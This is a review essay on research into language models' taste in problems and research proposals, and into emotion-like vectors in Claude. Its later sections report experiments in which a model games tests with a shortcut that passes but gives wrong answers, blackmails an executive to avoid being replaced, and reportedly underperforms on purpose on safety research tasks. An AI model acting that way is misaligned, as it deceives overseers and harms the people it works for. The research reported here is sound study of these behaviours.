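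Language models can also supply a reward at every step. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how much the things in view would help an agent find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They report a benefit, but they ran each version only three times, and the best single run didn't use the language model. They also asked the model how useful things were for a given goal, whereas OMNI's question is closer to the problem of choosing what to work on.

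### Which mathematics problems are interesting?

Choosing a robot's next exercise is a modest test. To choose its own problems in mathematics or science, a machine has to value what experts value, or at least have good reasons for disagreeing.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some university mathematics to rate school contest problems and variations on them from 0 to 100, and gave the same problems to 12 language models. The models matched people's average ratings well, accounting for between 48% and 78% of the variation, depending on the model. For comparison, when the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's.

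The details matched less well. Difficulty accounted for about half of the variation in interest for a typical person, but about 90% or more for the reasoning models. A machine that judged interest almost entirely by difficulty might choose problems that are hard but unimportant, such as finding the billionth digit of an arbitrary number. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also bore little relation to people's.

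Most models failed to reproduce how much people disagree. The researchers measured how far a model's ratings of a problem would have to shift, on average, to match the spread of human ratings. The distance was 21.2 points for GPT-5, compared with 9.5 between two groups of people. A well-chosen pool of several models came about as close as another group of people did. Disagreement matters for discovery because a field in which everyone has average taste will neglect many problems that someone with unusual taste would have tried.

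### Judging research proposals

Contest problems are short and already solved. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses a task closer to a working researcher's decision about how to spend the next few months. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt very confident about. The final test used 92 pairs with a clear gap in score, and the team estimates that another researcher would agree on these 77% of the time.

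The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Being good at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't make a model good at this kind of judgement.

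Baig and colleagues found two faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been warned against this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing it raised accuracy by 17 points. Better training might correct this fault. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

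A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes to judge each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web. The objection applies to the answer key as much as to the models, because nobody carried out the proposed research and the "right" answers are opinions that a few people formed quickly.

Other studies find a more basic fault: models seldom reject an idea clearly. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, avoided extreme scores when they rated the novelty of research ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), ratings by models from 2025 bunched in the upper middle of the scale, and their correlation with scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any quality. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers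 submitted to a machine-learning conference and found that models rated unsound ideas as sound.

Models may also be biased towards machine-written ideas. According to *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they tended to break ties in favour of model-generated research questions. Experts thought many of these questions copied the way researchers describe a gap in knowledge but were less original. A machine that used such a judge to choose its problems could end up working mostly on questions that only sound important.

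In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), however, a model compared finished research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. It matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and finished reports are probably easier to judge than plans because they contain results. Still, people are an unreliable standard in these tests, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

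### Predicting what will matter later

One way to avoid relying on experts who disagree is to see which work other researchers go on to use. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers had more citations. They used 720,341 pairs for training, each from the same field and period. They showed the models each test pair once in each order, and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right both times. A program that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

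| Test for a model with 30 billion parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after that period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which paper reviewers scored higher | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The smaller model's gains carried over to later papers. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when the researchers matched pairs by author and institution or by topic, so famous names and fashionable subjects can't fully explain the improvement.

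*TastyBench*, an early research update, reported a less encouraging result. Models close to the frontier were quite bad at ranking summarised papers by how fast they would gain citations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because speed of citation is a different measure.

Both groups accept that citations are a doubtful measure. A paper can collect them because it is useful, because it is early, or because everybody in a crowded field has to mention it. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly predicts that a paper on optimisation will be cited more than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that methods for generating data go out of date quickly. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but a paper can be worth writing even if few people cite it.

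Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as a reward model to teach another model to propose follow-up research. Three language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, but nobody tested the ideas. Optimising hard against a learned score can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, so the ideas may have become better, or they may only have come to resemble abstracts that score highly with such judges.

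In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with people's papers from 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models chose the same problems as people far more often than the same approaches. In one case, researchers retrained part of a network, while a model proposed leaving the network unchanged and adding components around it. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

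Zhong and colleagues tested whether models' proposals that match no human paper could be good ideas that people had missed. They had 11 reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from humans, assess 192 of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, reviewers put the expected success of the human papers at 71 and of the models' proposals at 50. The gap was 15 points for proposals that resembled a human paper and 26 for those that didn't, so reviewers thought the unusual ideas were the least likely to work. Overall ratings were about 11 points lower for the models' proposals than for the human papers, whether or not the proposals resembled one.

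There are reasons to be cautious about this. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Reviewers recognised most of the proposals as a machine's work, which may have affected their scores. Llama 4 Scout matched human research most closely but got the lowest ratings, so resemblance to human work is a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, although reviewers thought its ideas were less likely to succeed.

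### Whose standard is it?

A trained reward model can score an answer that no person has seen, by a standard that no designer could have written down. This is more than a machine could do if the argument about machines were right. But designers still decide whose judgements to collect, what to ask, and what counts as a mistake. Tong and colleagues chose citations, and the same network would have learned different preferences if they had chosen the opinions of ten safety researchers instead.

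People also learn their standards from others. A young mathematician picks up her taste from teachers, colleagues and the papers they admire, but it is still hers, largely because she can use it to disagree with them. If a subject her teachers dismissed keeps solving her problems, she comes to value it and may persuade them to do the same. A reward model with fixed weights can't revise its standards this way, because its training counted only disagreement with people as an error. In OMNI, the agent learns but its judge doesn't, so nothing the agent discovers in the kitchen changes what the language model judges interesting. For now, a learned judge is closer to a very detailed criterion set by a designer than to the machine's own evaluation.

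A standard learned from people's judgements becomes less reliable as new cases differ more from those people judged. The judge trained only on computer science also got better at judging physics papers, but it reached 71%, compared with 81% for a judge also trained on physics. Those papers were still written by people for much the same kind of reader. Learned scores go wrong when outputs are very different from the ones people compared. Open-ended search deliberately seeks unfamiliar outputs, so it leads a machine towards the cases where a learned standard is least reliable.

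Faldor and colleagues think a language model's sense of what is interesting might extend well beyond human examples if it had a growing archive of discoveries, but they don't test this. Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to show faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with new human judgements as often as necessary. This works only while people can assess new ideas quickly enough. Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues needed weeks to understand the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and someone with ten minutes to assess its central idea might well have rejected it.

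Silver and Sutton would rather have machines learn from consequences than from people's judgements. A machine that judges ideas could then revise its taste when an idea it had rated poorly turned out to work, as the mathematician does. But research can take years to produce results, and somebody still has to decide which results matter.

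## Do language models already have states that work like emotions?

Language models learned from human writing what people find interesting, and also how people behave when they are frightened, proud or desperate. A character's next action in a novel depends on what the character feels, so a model that keeps track of emotions can predict text better. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether it keeps track of emotions internally and whether this affects its own behaviour. They conclude that Claude has functional emotions, because its internal representations of an emotion help make it behave much as a person with that emotion would. They add that this does not show whether Claude feels anything.

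### Emotions as directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 very short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms.
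3. The researchers fed the stories back into Claude and averaged the numbers for each emotion. They started at the 50th token, when the emotion should have become clear.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations. What remained was the emotion vector.

Suppose each token had only two numbers and there were only two emotions. The desperate stories average (7, 4) and the calm ones average (3, 4), so the overall average is (5, 4). Subtracting it leaves (2, 0) for "desperate" and (−2, 0) for "calm". The second number becomes zero because it is the same in both sets of stories. Researchers can then measure how strongly a new text activates "desperate". They can also add a small multiple of (2, 0) to Claude's numbers while it works, which they call steering.

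The main difference among the vectors corresponds to valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the next to arousal (how intense it is). For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier psychological study, the correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler program might find the same pattern in the words alone, but it is a check that the method worked.

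A better test is whether the vectors respond to a change in meaning when the wording barely changes. In one message, a user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol, and want help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user sounds just as cheerful in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

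Some activations look like reactions to Claude's own circumstances. During a long programming job, the "desperate" activation grew stronger when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of a limited allowance and still had work to do. A shrinking allowance is a little like a draining battery, although nobody had given Claude a set point for it.

But the vectors aren't specific to Claude. They also activate for the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, depending on whose emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude writes a sad story for a cheerful user, "sad" may be active during the story and fade afterwards. The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. They trained a program to recognise a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else, and it did much better than chance on test conversations. On ordinary documents, however,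 it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they didn't trust it. A lasting mood might exist in a form they missed, but Claude can also work out the relevant emotion again from earlier text whenever it needs it.

### What Claude says it would rather do

To see whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. Every pair appeared in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Random answers would have produced similar scores, so Claude must have favoured some activities quite consistently.

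The researchers then measured how active each vector was while Claude read about each activity. Activities that evoked "blissful" more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that evoked "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influenced Claude's preferences, the researchers steered Claude while it read about one half of the activities, but not the other. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead is chosen about 77% of the time, and one with a 303-point deficit about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences before steering also changed them more (a correlation of 0.85).

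Claude seems to use something like a quick estimate of how good an option is, and changing that estimate changes what it chooses. The estimate resembles the value function to which Sutskever compares emotions. An earlier version of the model, without the training that made it an assistant, had largely the same preferences, except that it objected less to harmful tasks. Many of the preferences therefore probably came from human writing.

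These answers are still hypothetical, because Claude never had to do the activities or give anything up to get the one it picked. There is some evidence that learned evaluations also affect effort. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that its model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model had expressed even brief ethical doubt.

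### Desperate measures

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. The fastest ordinary method took about five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a shortcut could add them up almost instantly. For example, 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 is half the number of items times the sum of the first and last, or 2 × (3 + 9) = 24. A function that uses this shortcut can pass the tests but give wrong answers for other lists.

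In one run, the activation of "desperate" rose each time an honest attempt failed. It rose further as Claude considered the shortcut, and fell after the shortcut passed the tests.

The researchers then steered Claude during all seven tasks. Claude cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with Claude cheating about 65% of the time when it was suppressed and around 10% when it was increased.

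In a similar experiment on blackmail, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the released version too often recognised that the situation was a test. The table shows the effect of steering at half the maximum strength used on the coding tasks.

| Share of runs | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" |
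|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the list task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmailed the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |

Increasing either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so bad moods don't always cause bad behaviour. Suppressing "nervous" made it more common, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations. A little extra anger also led to more blackmail. With a lot of anger, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. Each emotion seems to have its own effect on behaviour, often the one we would expect in a person.

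A state can also push the model towards cheating without showing in its text. When "calm" was suppressed, Claude's text included outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was increased, Claude could cheat just as readily while its written reasoning stayed composed.

Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. The researchers found more blackmail where the "desperate" vector was naturally more active, but the match was imperfect, and they say many other factors must contribute. They also point out that the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which hardly apply to a language model. Finding a vector for an emotion is therefore weak evidence of anything like the emotion itself, and the evidence that matters is how Claude's behaviour changes when the vector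 does.

### Fear and the idea of fear

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026) say they think "functional emotions" is the wrong name for this. Their objection is about function, not about Claude having no body, no face and perhaps no feelings. They argue that emotions in people both interpret situations and reorganise how the mind works in response.

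They accept that Claude picks out what is emotionally important in a conversation, somewhat as people do when they appraise an event. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern for each emotion. A vector that represents fear the same way every time looks to them more like knowledge of what "fear" means than a state of fear.

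The point about consistency is not very convincing. Averaging 1,200 stories gives a single vector for fear however much the stories differ, so the method could hardly have revealed variation. Claude also has more than one pattern per emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it uses almost unrelated patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and those of the other person in the conversation.

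The distinction between a concept and a state is harder to dismiss. A reader can understand that a character is terrified without feeling afraid, and Claude uses the same vectors for characters as for itself. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the assistant is also a character, which the model plays whenever it talks to a user. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The model's performance includes real work, so a company that used the assistant to do its accounts would have good reason to care how desperate that character was.

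Goldenberg and Gross also require an emotion to reorganise the mind. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, and they better remember whatever seems important. Anger makes people more ready to confront someone, and guilt makes them more ready to repair the damage. These changes last longer than a reflex but usually fade once the situation is over. Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for this in Claude mixed. The vectors change what Claude writes, but so does everything else in a conversation, and the network performs the same sequence of calculations for each token whether or not the "afraid" vector is active.

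Goldenberg and Gross are right about the fixed sequence, but a model can still spend more or less time on a problem by writing more or fewer tokens before it answers. Its attention mechanism also uses the content of the text to determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Either could change with an emotion. In records from Claude's training, the "unsettled" and "hysterical" vectors were active when Claude checked the same answer repeatedly. In one case, it announced an "absolutely final" answer and then started checking again. This is only a correlation, and the checking may have activated the vectors. But Goldenberg and Gross go too far when they say that Claude's attention doesn't narrow and its decisions don't speed up, because Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure either.

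Goldenberg and Gross want evidence that emotion-like states change attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses, and that these changes last and affect several parts of the system together. They don't require a brain, and they think a crowd can be afraid in this sense because its members turn towards the threat together, decide faster, and stay on alert until the danger has passed.

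They don't describe a particular experiment, but researchers could give a model a long report containing one serious danger and fifty unrelated facts, and steer it toward "afraid" while it reads. If the state works like fear, the model should remember the danger better and the other facts worse, and take fewer steps before acting. It should also remain cautious for a while after the researchers stop steering, then return to normal once it learns that the danger is over.

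Other writers interpret the same results differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, treats the vectors as summaries of how good or bad a situation is that are available throughout the system, roughly as emotions are in animals. It also describes a more sceptical reading, in which the vectors are evidence of what models have imitated and don't count in favour of consciousness. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that an emotion is an organised pattern of change among internal states, so no single vector could be one. On that view, researchers would need to track how the states change over a whole episode, which is close to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

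### Acting on an evaluation and learning from it

The argument about machines depends more on whether these states direct learning than on whether they deserve the name "emotion". If Claude's states affect only what it writes after training, they could make it choose and behave more like a person without affecting what it learned.

Dopamine gives the brain an internal training signal. When language models learn by reinforcement, the signal usually comes from outside the model, as a test result or a reward model's score. Claude's emotion vectors, such as "proud" and "desperate", seem to act partly as a value estimate and perhaps help set priorities, but the training program doesn't use them to judge whether an attempt went well.

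These states are active during training, though. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at records of practice tasks from Claude's reinforcement learning. The "frustrated" state was active when a program didn't respond to Claude's clicks as expected, and the "panicked" state was active when Claude counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. This doesn't show that the states changed what the model learned.

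They could do so indirectly, because a training program can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose a model attempts an impossible programming task 100 times, and the automatic scorer rewards any answer that passes the tests. At the rates in the steering experiment, the model would cheat about 10 times with "calm" increased and about 70 times with "desperate" increased. The desperate model would give the training program about seven times as many successful cheats to reinforce, and might end up with a stronger habit of cheating. Emotions affect human learning partly in this way. For example, a frightened child who avoids the water gets little practice at swimming. But the researchers steered a finished model and didn't train it further, so the effect on a model's habits remains a prediction.

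They did find that training affected the states. The vectors were mostly in place before the model learned to be an assistant. That later training made "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active, and the shift was much the same for neutral and upsetting questions. The researchers suggest that the training was moving Claude away from both flattery and hostility. For example, when a user called it basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the finished one said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Anthropic's choices therefore helped set Claude's emotional tone, whether or not anyone intended this result.

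The case that these states direct learning would be much stronger if a model steered towards "calm" during training still cheated less after the steering was removed. That would mean the state had changed what the model learned.

### Learning without training

A model can also learn after training by writing things down. Cloos and colleagues left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents' networks never changed, so everything they learned had to be in their notes. They had no task or reward, so each agent decided what to try, whether it had worked, and what was worth recording.

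These decisions had large effects. In one later test, agents had to throw a cube onto the island's highest point without climbing any platform. More than half of the agents with no notes failed, compared with three of the 13 experienced ones. One experienced agent had noted the trick of throwing in mid-jump, and it succeeded in about 60 seconds. When the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from its notes, it took 19 minutes.

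That discovery began when one agent threw a cube in mid-jump and it went surprisingly high. The agent suspected that the cube was picking up the agent's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should rise less than one thrown from the ground. The agent tried this and found that the cube reached a height of 8.07 instead of 8.77. The island's designers didn't know about the effect because an AI model had written the code and added it unasked. The agent therefore couldn't have been working towards an answer they had planted.

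Another agent learned the wrong lesson. It recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts it only about two centimetres, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the later tests, although the other agents managed it by combining a jump with a move. The note worked rather like one of Damasio's somatic markers, ruling out an option before the agent had to think about it. It also carried the same danger, because an agent that avoids an option gets no chance to find out that it was wrong about it.

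When the researchers left out the file's description of the agents as curious and cut the other instructions to a few words, five more agents took up much the same range of activities. The description also wasn't enough on its own. Ten agents that ran on other companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, received it and did far less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The difference must come largely from the models and the software that ran them, not from being told to be curious.

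The agents still had help. Whenever one stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted, a reminder that a child at play rarely needs. Some answered with a single full stop and did nothing. In early trials, agents left running for several hours often fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour. The blank memory files also came with advice to label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged the experiments. Even the five agents without the description of a curious character had these files.

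The island has an advantage over Anthropic's questions as evidence about preferences, because an agent that chose one activity had less time for others. It also suggests that training doesn't entirely fix a model's preferences. The 13 agents had the same network, instructions and surroundings, yet one spent most of its time drawing with cubes while others kept returning to the hilltops. Small early differences ended up in each agent's notes, and the notes affected what it did next.

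Cloos and colleagues don't identify what inside the model made one activity more attractive than another, and Sofroniew and colleagues didn't study an agent that was free to choose its own activities. The two lines of research could be combined, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose emotion vectors are known, also spent ten hours on the island, in 13 separate runs. Its vector for "surprised" activates strongly when a user mentions an attachment that isn't there. Researchers could check whether the same vector is active just before an agent decides to run an experiment, and then suppress the vector. If the agent ran fewer experiments, wrote less useful notes and did worse on later tasks, a state inside the model would be directing what it learned.
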